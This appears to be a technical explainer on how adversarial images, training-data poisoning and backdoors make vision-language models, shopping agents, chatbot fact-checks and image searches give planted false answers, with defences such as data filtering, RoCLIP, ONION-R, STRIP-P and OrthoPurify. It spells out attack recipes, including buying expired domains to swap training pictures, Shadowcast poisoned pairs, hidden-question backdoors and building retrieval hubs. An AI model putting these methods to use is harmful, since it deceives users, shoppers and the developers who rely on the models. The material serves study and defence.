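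The team showed models a $50 watch beside a $440 Casio G-Shock. All of them recommended the Casio, but all switched to the $50 watch after an alteration made it resemble a $10,000 Rolex. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can shop for its user, recommended a toy watch made of candy from a page of Amazon results, calling it "more premium" than its competitors. An attack can also target a competitor's product. After an alteration of only 4/255 made an Apple Watch resemble a candy watch, most of the six models stopped recommending it. The study gives no success rate across many products, so a shop can't use these examples to estimate how often its own assistant would fail.

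Zhang and colleagues also got disallowed pictures past several content filters, which shows that the same weakness affects automated decisions as well as answers to people.

### When the planted answer falls apart

Long answers can expose the attack. When asked an open question about the altered Tylenol box, Grok gave the false warning and then explained it by discussing Roaccutane, a name that appears nowhere on the box. Asking for a one-sentence answer removed this clue. Grok also recommended a worn-out pair of shoes for their "Air Jordan styling", a phrase that a shopper might notice was odd if the shoes had no brand.

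Text in the picture can also defeat the attack. When the team altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. In another test, the team altered the whole screenshot and asked what the article reported about the person. The model still read the headline, found the article and gave the correct name.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training a model's behaviour can help defend against this attack, although they conclude that such defences are irrelevant to it. Refusing to name the man in the arrest story protected him, and explaining the reasons for an answer gave users something to check. They also recommend longer explanations. A model could also learn to state what it has recognised ("this appears to be a box of Natalben") before giving medical advice. A sighted user would spot a mismatch at once, but a blind user would need a barcode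 or another person to detect it.

### Whether people believe the answers

The case studies measured models' answers but not their effect on people's beliefs. Other research makes it likely that false answers change some people's minds. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. In its experiment with 1,592 people in the US, chatbots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

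An older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), tested what happens when the chatbot is wrong. The model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its verdicts didn't significantly improve people's overall judgement. When it labelled a true headline false, people believed that headline less. The two experiments had different results on how much AI fact-checks help, but in both, the fact-checks influenced what people believed.

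Neither experiment used altered photographs. Renault and colleagues found that people's responses to Grok's verdicts divided along party lines when they knew the verdicts came from Grok. Research cited in *Fact-check?* (2026) found that some users tag Grok only to mock whoever wrote the post, and that its answers often reach few people. The moon landing is also a poor test of persuasion because most people already know it happened, whereas they would know much less about a photograph from last night's protest.

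An experiment could settle this at fairly low cost. One group would see an unfamiliar photograph with the chatbot's correct answer, another would see an altered copy with the planted answer, and a third would see the original with a false caption and no chatbot. If 30% of people believed the false caption and 40% believed the planted answer, about 350 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison with the caption matters most because it would show how much the chatbot's authority adds to the effect of a false claim.

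### Cheaper ways to get the same result

People who want to deceive seldom need an algorithm to alter pixels. After a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, describe how some opposition accounts simply called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed that it was real. In 2024, someone added a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from a Gaza hospital, and people circulated the altered image as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. Alimardani and Rigot point out that such lies can work even if fact-checking exposes them, because they only need to create a period of doubt.

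Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers in other settings have often preferred simpler methods. They reply that a chatbot's user has no sign that anything is wrong, so the attack does harm because it is invisible. This is a good reply when a chatbot would otherwise expose the lie. Readers who see a false caption can ask Grok and get the truth, unless the picture has been altered to make Grok's answer false too.

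But ordinary fakes sometimes pass the check without such help. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly defended an edited photograph of a White House dinner as authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the same photograph, and Copilot answered that it didn't have enough evidence. An ordinary edit was enough to fool Grok, but a forger who also needed to fool ChatGPT and Gemini might have had reason to make the image adversarial. Adversarial images will therefore become more attractive to forgers as chatbots get better at catching ordinary fakes and gain people's trust.

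Shopping is probably the strongest reason to worry about manipulated images now. A seller already controls the product picture and profits from each sale, and a shopping agent may act before any person looks at the picture. A false written description would be easier to produce, but a customer can quote it in a complaint, while a seller can much more easily deny planting a faint pattern in a photograph.

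No public report appears to document anyone using an adversarial image to plant a false answer in this way outside a test. Zhang and colleagues discuss such attacks only as a future possibility. They reported the weakness to xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and received no reply. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, though, because Grok makes so many ordinary mistakes that a planted one would be hard to notice.

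### Mistakes about unaltered news photographs

The Tow Center's 2025 test, described in CJR, gave seven chatbots ten real pictures by professional photojournalists. The chatbots rarely identified the place, date and photographer, and each of them called at least one picture AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mislabeled six of the ten this way. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph from Gaza fake because it had found no copy in the news.

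Most of these chatbots turned the picture into a written description and searched for the description instead of matching the image itself. Many different pictures can fit one description. One model mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for a shelled kitchen in Ukraine. Another mistook a flood in Valencia for one in Venice because someone in the picture wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

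Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in August 2026 that Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models had made 39 major errors in five months, many of them about pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. The count doesn't show how often the models make errors, because Full Fact asked only about claims it was already investigating and didn't publish the total number of questions. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to posts rather than the image files. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its public website rejected the same claims when the company repeated the test.

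Some evidence also favours the chatbots. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok cited the Persian-language fact-checkers Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages during the first 40 days of the Iran war, often to correct false claims. That count excludes Grok's replies that cited nobody, which may well be worse. For posts in general, *Fact-check?* cites a sample of 188 on which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The professionals agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so disagreement with one of them doesn't always mean Grok was wrong.

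An ordinary mistake by a chatbot can discredit a photograph as much as a planted mistake can. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* reported that in 2025 Grok wrongly said a photograph of a starving child in Gaza was taken in Yemen, and users then accused the French newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for publishing it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, Gemini and Grok also wrongly said a photograph of graves in Minab was taken in Turkey or Indonesia.

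### Comparing ordinary errors with planted ones

In an example with invented figures, a chatbot checks a million news photographs in a month and gets 10% of ordinary checks wrong. Attackers post 20 altered photographs, and users ask about each one 100 times. The attack works every time on 12 of them. Only 1% of the ordinary errors concern something important, such as a disputed election or a massacre, but all of the altered photographs do.

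| | Ordinary errors | Planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | 998,800 | 1,200 |
| Share wrong | 10% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 99,880 | 1,200 |
| Share about something important | 1% | 100% |
| Important wrong answers | about 1,000 | 1,200 |

In this example, ordinary errors outnumber planted ones by 83 to 1, so a developer who wants to improve average accuracy should start with the ordinary errors. But planted errors make up about 55% of the important errors, or about 11% if there were a tenth as many attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks there are, so the example can't show which problem is bigger in practice. Even so, a low average error rate is weak evidence that a system is reliable on photographs that someone has a reason to attack.

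Planted errors may also be harder for a crowd to correct, because a successful alteration pushes every answer the same way. When a chatbot gives different users contradictory answers about one photograph, as Grok did with a photograph of troops in Los Angeles (DW, 2025), people can tell from the contradiction that something is wrong. Some ordinary errors are just as persistent as planted ones, however. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* describes how Grok repeatedly labelled a real photograph of the fire as AI-generated.

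A newsroom that suspects tampering can get the original file from the photographer or agency, then ask the same model the same question several times about both the original and the posted copy. If the model is wrong about both, changes to the posted copy probably aren't the cause. If it is consistently wrong only about the posted copy, someone may have altered it. One attempt with each isn't enough, because the Tow Center found that a chatbot could label a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, with no attacker involved.

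## Checking training data and supplied models for poisoning

Someone who can change a model's training data or finished weights can make it give false answers about unaltered photographs. Altering a photograph, by contrast, misleads the model without changing it.

Targeted poisoning makes a model misread one chosen picture or subject, such as a politician's face. A backdoor makes it misbehave on any picture that contains a trigger, such as a small square of coloured pixels. An ordinary accuracy test can reveal targeted poisoning only if its pictures include the affected subject, and a backdoor only if they include the trigger.

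### How a few false pairs change a model

CLIP-style training pulls each picture's embedding towards the embedding of its caption. If *p*ᵢᵢ is the probability the model currently gives to picture *i*'s own caption, and ℓᵢ is the part of the loss that matches the picture to its caption, the strength of the pull is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ii}}=\frac{1-p_{ii}}{\tau}$$

where *s*ᵢᵢ is the similarity between the two embeddings and τ is the temperature. In the earlier example, the correct caption had 77% of the probability, so the strength is 0.23/τ. Suppose an attacker adds a photograph of one brand of tablets with a caption that names another brand, and the model gives that caption a probability of 1%. The strength is then 0.99/τ, more than four times as great, and it stays high until the model has learned the false match. VLM training works similarly, because it pushes hardest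 on words to which the model gave a low probability.

A false image-caption pair also competes mainly with accurate pairs about the same subject. A web collection may contain millions of pictures of cats but only a dozen of a particular brand of tablets, so a few false captions about the tablets can outweigh the true ones.

Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that three false pairs in a collection of 3 million captioned pictures (0.0001%) could be enough to make a CLIP-style model misclassify one chosen picture. A backdoor required about 300 false pairs (0.01%), probably because the model has to learn to respond to the trigger whatever else the picture shows.

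Carlini and Terzis assumed that the attacker could write the captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack in which the attacker can't. Its target is LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs that lists the pictures' web addresses but doesn't include the pictures. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers looked for captions that mentioned their target labels and had pictures on domains that cost $1,000 in total. They then simulated the attack, without harming anyone else, by swapping the pictures in their own copy of the collection.

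They replaced 1,000 pictures, or one in every 400,000:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{400{,}000{,}000}=0.0000025=0.00025\%$$

The trained model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. The poisoned share of the training data was only two and a half times the share in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, even though the attacker couldn't change any captions. The test used one trained model and ten target labels, so 60% is a rough estimate. An attempt costs $1,000, so the attack could be worthwhile even without a high success rate.

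### Poisoned pairs that look correct

Anyone who looked at one of those swapped pictures would see that it didn't match its caption. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed poisoned pairs in which the picture appears to match the caption. In one test, they tried to make a VLM identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden.

The attacker starts with photographs of Biden. A VLM describes each one, and a language model rewrites the description so that it clearly names Biden. The attacker then alters each photograph, using the same kind of search as in the attacks on finished models, until the vision encoder's output for it is nearly the same as for a photograph of Trump. Each pixel value can change by at most 8/255.

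A reviewer sees an image of Biden with a correct description of him. During training, however, the language model receives visual tokens that resemble Trump's, paired with text about Biden, and learns to connect the two. Fine-tuning usually leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so the alteration to the image still works when training starts.

As few as 50 of these pairs were enough. The clean training set had 3,500 pairs, so 50 would be about 1.4% of the total. That is a far larger share than in the web-scale attack, but fine-tuning sets are often small, and one supplier could easily contribute 50 examples. Altering a picture took 86 seconds on average, or about 72 minutes for all 50.

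In another test, poisoning made the model mistake a car's check-engine light for a low-fuel warning. In two more, it changed the opinions the model expressed rather than the names it gave to objects, so the model described junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. These answers may be harder to notice than a wrong name, because the model correctly identifies a hamburger and then gives plausible reasons to eat it.

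The attacker needs access to the target model's vision encoder but no control over its training. Xu and colleagues also made poisoned pairs with two other open VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and these still worked on LLaVA-1.5. All three models date from 2023, so a firm would have to repeat the test on a current model.

### When a deceived captioner labels another model's data

Many developers now discard the captions they find on the web and have a VLM write new ones. This removes the simplest kind of false image-caption pair, because the VLM replaces the attacker's caption with a correct one. But it also lets attackers target the VLM with images that cause it to write false captions, which then enter the training set.

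Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, tested this on models that generate pictures from text. They first examined the documentation of 13 such models and found nothing useful about the training data for three of them. All the documented models released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions from a vision-language model (VLM), and every developer except OpenAI and Google used a VLM that anyone can download. An attacker can therefore often get a copy of the captioner and prepare pictures designed to make it write false captions.

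In one example, an attacker alters pictures of sunflowers so that the captioner describes them as cows. An image generator trained on the resulting image-caption pairs draws sunflowers when a user asks for a cow.

The altered pictures succeeded more than 70% of the time against each of three open captioners, and more than 73% of the time against commercial captioners on Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure, whose internals the attacker couldn't see. After training on poisoned pairs, three image generators produced the attacker's subject for 94–99% of the affected prompts. These figures measure separate steps, and an attacker also has to get the pictures into a developer's collection, so none of them is the chance that a picture posted online will change a finished product.

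The effect depends on how many honest pictures of the subject there are. If an attacker plants *k* pictures, each deceives the captioner with probability *s*, and the collection has *n* honest pictures of the subject the attacker has chosen, the share of that subject's captions that are false is about

$$\frac{sk}{n+sk}$$

Suppose *k* is 500 and *s* is 73%, which gives 365 false captions. If the collection has 2,000 honest pictures of the subject, about 15% of the subject's captions are false. If it has only 100 honest pictures, the share rises to about 78%. In a collection of 100 million pictures, the false captions would make up less than 0.0004% of all captions in both cases.

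Captioning models can also train on machine-written captions, as Qwen3-VL did, but the results for image generators may not apply to them. An image generator learns to reproduce the sunflowers visible in the altered picture. If a new VLM's encoder responds to that picture as if it showed a cow, the caption "a cow" matches what the language model receives, and the pair teaches it little that is false. If the encoder responds to the sunflowers instead, the VLM learns to call real sunflowers cows. The danger should therefore be greater when the captioner and the new VLM have different encoders.

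Ordinary captioning errors spread the same way, without an attacker. If a captioner regularly mentions a fork beside a plate when there is none, a model trained on its captions can learn to do the same.

### Backdoors that leave ordinary answers intact

To create a backdoor, an attacker trains the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with the trigger:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{ordinary}}\log p(a\mid x,q)\;-\sum_{\text{triggered}}\log p(a^{*}\mid x+t,q)$$

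Here *x* + *t* is a picture with the trigger added, and *a*\* is the answer the attacker wants. The left-hand term preserves the model's normal behaviour, and the right-hand term trains the model to output *a*\* when the trigger is present.

In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in BLIP-2, an open VLM from 2023, by changing only its projector. The trigger was a square of 20 by 20 pixels, less than 0.8% of the picture. When it was present, the model inserted a chosen word, sentence or web address into an otherwise normal caption. An extra term in the loss kept the rest of the caption sensible. Without it, the model sometimes wrote phrases like "eating a spoon".

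| | Original model | Backdoored model, ordinary pictures | Backdoored model, triggered pictures | Phrase inserted when triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captions on Flickr30K (CIDEr) | 95.1 | 96.4–97.6 | 95.6–99.4 | 99.2–99.6% |
| Answers on VQAv2 (accuracy score) | 66.1 | 65.5–66.7 | 65.4–66.2 | 99.5–99.7% |

Lyu and colleagues removed the inserted phrase from the text generated for triggered pictures before scoring it. The backdoored model was about as accurate as the original, so a firm could not detect the backdoor by comparing their benchmark scores. A user who heard an accurate description followed by a web address might well trust the address.

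A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary object instead of an artificial pattern. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) made LLaVA insert a fixed phrase into its caption whenever a chosen object, such as a dog, was prominent in the picture. The attack worked 96–100% of the time on three collections. A filter that cleans the picture can't remove a real dog, and one such filter stopped the pixel-based backdoors they tested but not this one. However, an ordinary test set with a few dogs in it would expose the phrase, so an attacker would do better to choose a rare object.

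Their other attack hides a concept so that, for example, the model stops mentioning cats and calls them dogs or something else. The attacker temporarily adds a layer in which each number stands for a concept, finds the concepts most closely linked to the word "cat", and trains the model as if those concepts were absent. The attacker then removes the layer, so the finished model has its original structure. The attack needs no training example that mentions a cat, so a search of the data for suspicious cat captions would find nothing.

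On COCO, this removed 98.9% of the original model's mentions of cats. On the smaller Flickr30K and Flickr8K collections, it removed 70.5% and 34.1%. Other captions got noticeably worse on COCO, where CIDEr fell from 137.9 to 118.5. A firm could spot a drop that large if it had the original model for comparison.

Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, describe a subtler backdoor, which makes the model answer a different question from the one the user asked. If a user asked for the strength of some tablets, the model could give the number of tablets in the pack. That answer appears on the box, reads naturally, and changes from picture to picture.

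To build the backdoor, the attacker trains a "teacher" copy of the model to answer the hidden question on triggered pictures. A second copy then learns to give the same answers when the user asks something else. The trigger is faint random noise, which Tran and Nguyen chose because it looks natural. Photographs taken in dim light contain similar noise, so one taken by a blind person might set off the backdoor by accident.

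In Phantasia's main tests, the hidden question was which colours were most prominent. On triggered pictures, the model BLIP gave the attacker's answer 55.2% of the time on one question-answering benchmark and 73.1% on another. Older backdoor methods, retrained for the same purpose, reached 51.7–54.6% on the first benchmark. The danger therefore comes mostly from the hidden question itself, which other attackers could use without Phantasia's more elaborate training.

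All of these backdoors require control over training, but BadSem, the attack in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025), requires only contributing some of the fine-tuning data. Its trigger is a mismatch between the question and the picture, such as a question about a pizza when the picture shows a cake. With 50 poisoned examples added to 5,000 clean ones, the backdoor worked on 89–96% of pictures in tests of two open VLMs. A picture counted as a success if any one of several mismatched questions worked. When the question matched the picture, the backdoor activated at most 0.12% of the time.

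Users can set off this backdoor without knowing it. Zhong and colleagues mention children and colour-blind people, who may name the wrong object or colour. BLV people are probably at greater risk, because they often have to ask about an object without knowing whether it is in the frame.

### The access each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know about the model |
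| --- | --- | --- |
| False pairs (Carlini and Terzis) | A few pictures and their captions | Nothing |
| Replaced web pictures | Pictures on expired domains, but not their captions | Nothing |
| Shadowcast | About 50 pairs in a fine-tuning set | Its vision encoder, or a similar open model |
| BadSem | About 1% of a fine-tuning set | Nothing |
| Adversarial mislabelling | Pictures that a developer collects from the web | The captioner, or a similar open model |
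| TrojVLM and the concept backdoors | The training data and the training process | Everything |
| Phantasia | The training process, but not the buyer's own data | Everything |

A firm's exposure depends on where its model and data come from.

| What the firm does | Main threats | What it can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains a model on web data | False pairs, replaced pictures and deceived captioners | The data, the captions and the training method |
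| Fine-tunes an existing model | Shadowcast and BadSem, plus any backdoor already in the model | Its own data, and the origin of the model |
| Downloads a finished model | TrojVLM, the concept backdoors and Phantasia | The origin of the file, the weights and the answers |
| Calls a commercial service | Any of these, at the provider | Only the answers |

For a firm that fine-tunes a model, the main concern is usually a small dataset from an unfamiliar supplier. Fifty bad examples could matter in a set of a few thousand but would probably have little effect on a common subject in a collection of 400 million. Outsourcing the fine-tuning is even riskier, because it gives the contractor all the access that TrojVLM requires.

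A firm that downloads weights can avoid much of the risk with little effort by getting them from the original publisher and comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since its release, but not that the publisher's own training was free of poisoning.

A firm that calls a commercial service has the least control. It can ask the provider where the training data came from and who wrote the captions, but it cannot inspect either. The provider has a strong interest in keeping its weights clean, so an outsider would more realistically try to poison the model through its web training data.

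### Filtering training data

Reading a random sample of the data is a poor way to find a rare attack. If a share *f* of the pairs is poisoned, a reviewer needs to check about 3/*f* of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For the web-scale attack, that is

$$\frac{3}{0.0000025}=1{,}200{,}000$$

At five seconds per pair, the review would take one person about ten months of full-time work. A reviewer could read a fine-tuning set of 3,550 pairs in full, but would see nothing wrong with pairs poisoned by Shadowcast.

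Replaced pictures are simpler to guard against. The publisher of a collection can record a checksum for each picture when it compiles the list, and developers can reject any picture that no longer matches. This check also rejects harmless pictures that a website has resized or compressed, and it does not catch pictures that were already poisoned when the publisher compiled the list.

A developer can also have a trusted CLIP-style model score every picture against its caption and discard the worst matches. How well this works should depend on the attack:

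| Attack | What a person sees | What a CLIP-style filter is likely to register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced web picture | A mismatch | A mismatch |
| Shadowcast | A match (Biden with text about Biden) | A mismatch (features of Trump with text about Biden) |
| Adversarial mislabelling | A mismatch (sunflowers with text about a cow) | A match (features of a cow with text about a cow) |

The right-hand column follows from how the attacks work and assumes that the alteration also misleads the filter's encoder. If so, people and filters each miss what the other catches, and a developer needs both. Manual review is most useful for pairs about subjects with few unpoisoned pictures, where a small number of false captions does the most damage.

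The similarity filter will also discard good data. Two politicians in similar suits may have very similar embeddings, so a threshold strict enough to catch Shadowcast could remove many accurate captions. Filters for vague captions don't help against adversarial mislabelling either. Wu and colleagues chose a method that makes the captioner write detailed false captions, partly to get past such filters.

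Another option is to process the pictures before captioning them. Wu and colleagues found that simple transformations disrupted most of their alterations, but that an attacker could design pictures to withstand them. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and reconstructs it with a generative model, was a stronger defence. However, it lowered caption quality and took more computation, which becomes substantial over millions of pictures.

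A developer could instead caption each picture with two models and discard the pictures whose captions conflict. But an altered picture can cause several models to make the same mistake, as Jia and colleagues showed in their August 2026 test of commercial models.

### Changing how the model trains

Some defences try to prevent a model from learning the poisoned pairs that remain in its training data. RoCLIP, a 2023 method for CLIP-style models, periodically replaces each picture's caption with the one that best matches the picture from a large random pool of captions. A photograph of a cat with a false caption about a truck will then usually get another picture's caption about a cat, which weakens the false association.

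In its developers' tests, RoCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%, and that of backdoor attacks to 0%. When the attacker poisoned as much as 1% of the data, RoCLIP had to re-match captions more often to keep the attack's success rate at 12.5%, and the model became less accurate on some tasks. The method also depends on the caption pool containing a better caption for the image. For a rare brand of tablets, for example, the attacker's captions may be the only ones that mention the brand.

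Semantic Shield (2024) uses a language model to list what the things named in a caption should look like. Training then discourages the new model from paying attention to areas of the picture that match nothing on the list. A square of coloured pixels in the corner matches nothing, so the model is less likely to learn it as a trigger. Semantic Shield reports strong protection against several attacks with little loss of accuracy. The method probably offers much less protection against a concept backdoor, because a trigger such as a dog can also be legitimately mentioned in the caption.

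Both defences apply while a model is being trained to match images with text. They can't help a firm that has already downloaded a poisoned encoder, and they weren't designed for fine-tuning a VLM on questions and answers.

### Looking for a backdoor in the answers

A firm that has only the model's answers can still look for signs of a backdoor. Tran and Nguyen adapted two older detection methods to VLMs. The first, ONION-R, looks for words that don't belong in the sentence. It uses a language model to calculate the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its wording is, with and without each word:

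$$F_i=\mathrm{PPL}(\text{sentence})-\mathrm{PPL}(\text{sentence without word } i)$$

A high value means the sentence becomes much more natural without the word. ONION-R removes such words repeatedly until the sentence looks normal. It cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and that of a similar backdoor, VLOOD, from 93.2% to 2.9%. It had no effect on Phantasia, whose answers contain no odd words. It could also harm the output of a clean model that reads labels, since the name of an uncommon medicine may look as out of place as a planted phrase.

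The second method, STRIP-P, mixes the suspect picture with other pictures and measures how much the perplexity of the answers varies. If a backdoor always produces the same phrase, the perplexity varies very little. The test separated almost all poisoned pictures from clean ones for two older attacks. It detected Phantasia only when the hidden question called for a different kind of answer from the user's question, such as two words where the user expected a full description. An attacker can avoid detection by choosing a hidden question that calls for the same kind of answer.

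STRIP-P also needs a picture that contains the trigger, so it would find nothing in a clean test set. A firm could run it on users' photographs after launch.

### Repairing a backdoored model

Continuing to train a backdoored model on clean data is an unreliable repair. Zhong and colleagues could not remove the backdoor from their models by fine-tuning them on 500 clean examples, or by using a system prompt that told the models not to answer misleading questions.

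*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more precise repair called OrthoPurify. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning changes a model's weights mainly along a few directions. Yang and colleagues compared these directions in clean and backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5. Most were less than 30° apart, but the backdoored versions also had at least one direction more than 70° away from the clean ones.

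A defender rarely has an honest version of the same fine-tuned model, so OrthoPurify makes a rough substitute. It takes the public weights from before fine-tuning and trains them for eight steps on 64 clean examples. That is far too little to produce a good model, but enough to show which directions honest training would take. The method then compares the ten main directions of each model and removes any in the suspect model that are more than 50° from the honest ones:

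$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{suspect}}-(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{original}})\,DD^{\top}$$

The columns of *D* are the directions to remove, and the rest of the fine-tuning stays in place. The whole repair took 46 seconds on one graphics card.

These results are for captioning with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Fine-pruning deletes the parts of the network that are least active on clean pictures and then retrains the rest.

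| Backdoor and trigger | Success with no repair | After training on 1,000 clean examples | After fine-pruning | After OrthoPurify | CIDEr before and after OrthoPurify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet (patch of noise) | 99.8% | 59.0% | 96.9% | 0% | 70.9 → 71.6 |
| Blended (faint cartoon over the picture) | 95.7% | 19.3% | 55.1% | 0% | 67.9 → 70.0 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.8% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 68.0 → 69.8 |
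| ISSBA (hidden text) | 99.4% | 36.9% | 16.0% | 0% | 66.0 → 64.9 |
| TrojVLM (patch) | 100% | 96.1% | 70.3% | 0% | 79.2 → 74.1 |
| VLOOD (patch) | 99.8% | 91.0% | 22.7% | 0% | 25.0 → 25.0 |

OrthoPurify also reduced the attack success rate to 0% for all six backdoors on question answering, and on both tasks with LLaVA-1.5. Each figure comes from 512 test pictures, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Further training on clean data sometimes suppressed a backdoor only by severely reducing the model's accuracy. On question answering with Qwen3-VL, it cut the Blended backdoor's success rate from 97.5% to 0.2%, but the model's accuracy score fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

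A control experiment supports the explanation. Yang and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen directions from LLaVA-1.5, and the six backdoors still worked between 37% and 71% of the time on average, so the result depends on which directions are removed, not just how many.

An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can defeat its default settings. Yang and colleagues trained a BadNet backdoor with a penalty for moving away from the benign directions, and the backdoor still worked 91–96% of the time after OrthoPurify was applied. Lowering the threshold from 50° to 30° cut the success rate to at most 25%, and lowering it to 20° cut it to 0%. A stronger penalty destroyed the backdoor. A cautious firm should therefore start at 20° and measure how much accuracy it loses. This evidence comes from one kind of backdoor in one model, so a cleverer attacker may still get around the lower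 threshold.

The repair can also damage an unpoisoned model. It lowered the question-answering score of an unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 from 71.0 to 66.9, although the other three unpoisoned models in the test improved slightly. The results also depend on the source of the clean examples. When they came from a different image collection, the repair still removed a BadNet backdoor, but CIDEr fell from 121.5 to 111.8 instead of rising to 125.9.

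OrthoPurify can't work without trustworthy original weights. If the attacker poisoned the original model, the backdoor is in both sets of weights, and subtracting one from the other removes it from the difference that the method examines. A firm that receives a model with no public predecessor can't use the method, because it has no original weights to subtract.

Yang and colleagues didn't test the repair on Phantasia or the concept backdoors. In their main tests, every backdoor produced "you have been hacked lol", a phrase unrelated to any picture. Training a model to answer a second sensible question may change its weights in ways that look much more like ordinary training, so the 0% result on these six backdoors is weak evidence that OrthoPurify would remove a backdoor that makes the model answer a hidden question.

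If a firm suspects such a backdoor and has the original weights and its own fine-tuning data, it should discard the supplied model and repeat the fine-tuning itself. If it can't, it can at least ask the supplied model and the original the same questions about its users' photographs, and have people examine the cases where only the supplied model is wrong. The photographs should include dim and noisy ones, and some questions should be about things that aren't in the picture.

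## Protecting an image search from planted images

Even if nobody has poisoned an image search's encoder, anyone who can add a picture to the collection may be able to push it to the top of the results for unrelated queries. A multimodal RAG system that answers from the top result would then use the attacker's picture.

### Why some images turn up too often by accident

Image searches return some pictures, which researchers call hubs, far too often without anyone intending it. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 COCO pictures using 25,000 captions, five for each picture. A perfect search would rank each picture first five times, but the most common hub ranked first 102 times.

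Averages explain part of this. Let *u*₁ to *u*ₙ be the embeddings of *n* queries and *v* the embedding of an image, all scaled to length 1. The image's average similarity to the queries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\cdot v=c\cdot v,\qquad\text{where } c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i$$

Images whose embeddings point towards *c*, the average query, are more similar to queries in general, so some of them rank first in searches where another image is a better match. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) describes the same bias for ordinary distances, where points near the middle of the data tend to be the nearest neighbours of many others.

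Many dimensions make the problem worse. On a flat map, a town can be the nearest neighbour of at most six other towns. The limit is 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24, and embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that as dimensions increase, a few points become hubs, the neighbours of very many others. Most points therefore rarely appear in anyone's results, as *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) also found. Hubs may be one reason a shopper never sees a lamp that is in stock.

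### Making a hub on purpose

An attacker can turn almost any picture, such as an advertisement, into a hub. The attacker collects typical queries and averages their embeddings to get *c*. The same kind of pixel-limited search used in the attacks on VLMs then moves the picture's embedding towards *c*. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the collection or exactly what people will search for.

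One picture could outrank a photograph of a horse in a search for horses and a photograph of a pizza in a search for pizzas. To see how, suppose that embeddings have only five numbers. The first stands for something that all captions share, the next three stand for horses, pizzas and buses, and the last stands for something that all photographs share.

| | Shared by captions | Horse | Pizza | Bus | Shared by photographs |
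| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query: "a horse in a field" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query: "a slice of pizza" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Query: "a red bus" | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average query | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Photograph of a horse | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Photograph of a pizza | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Photograph of a bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Altered advertisement | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.85 |

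The query and picture vectors all have length 1, so multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives the cosine. The horse query scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 with the photograph of a horse and 0 with the other two photographs. It scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.40 with the advertisement. The same arithmetic applies to the other two queries, so the advertisement comes first in all three searches.

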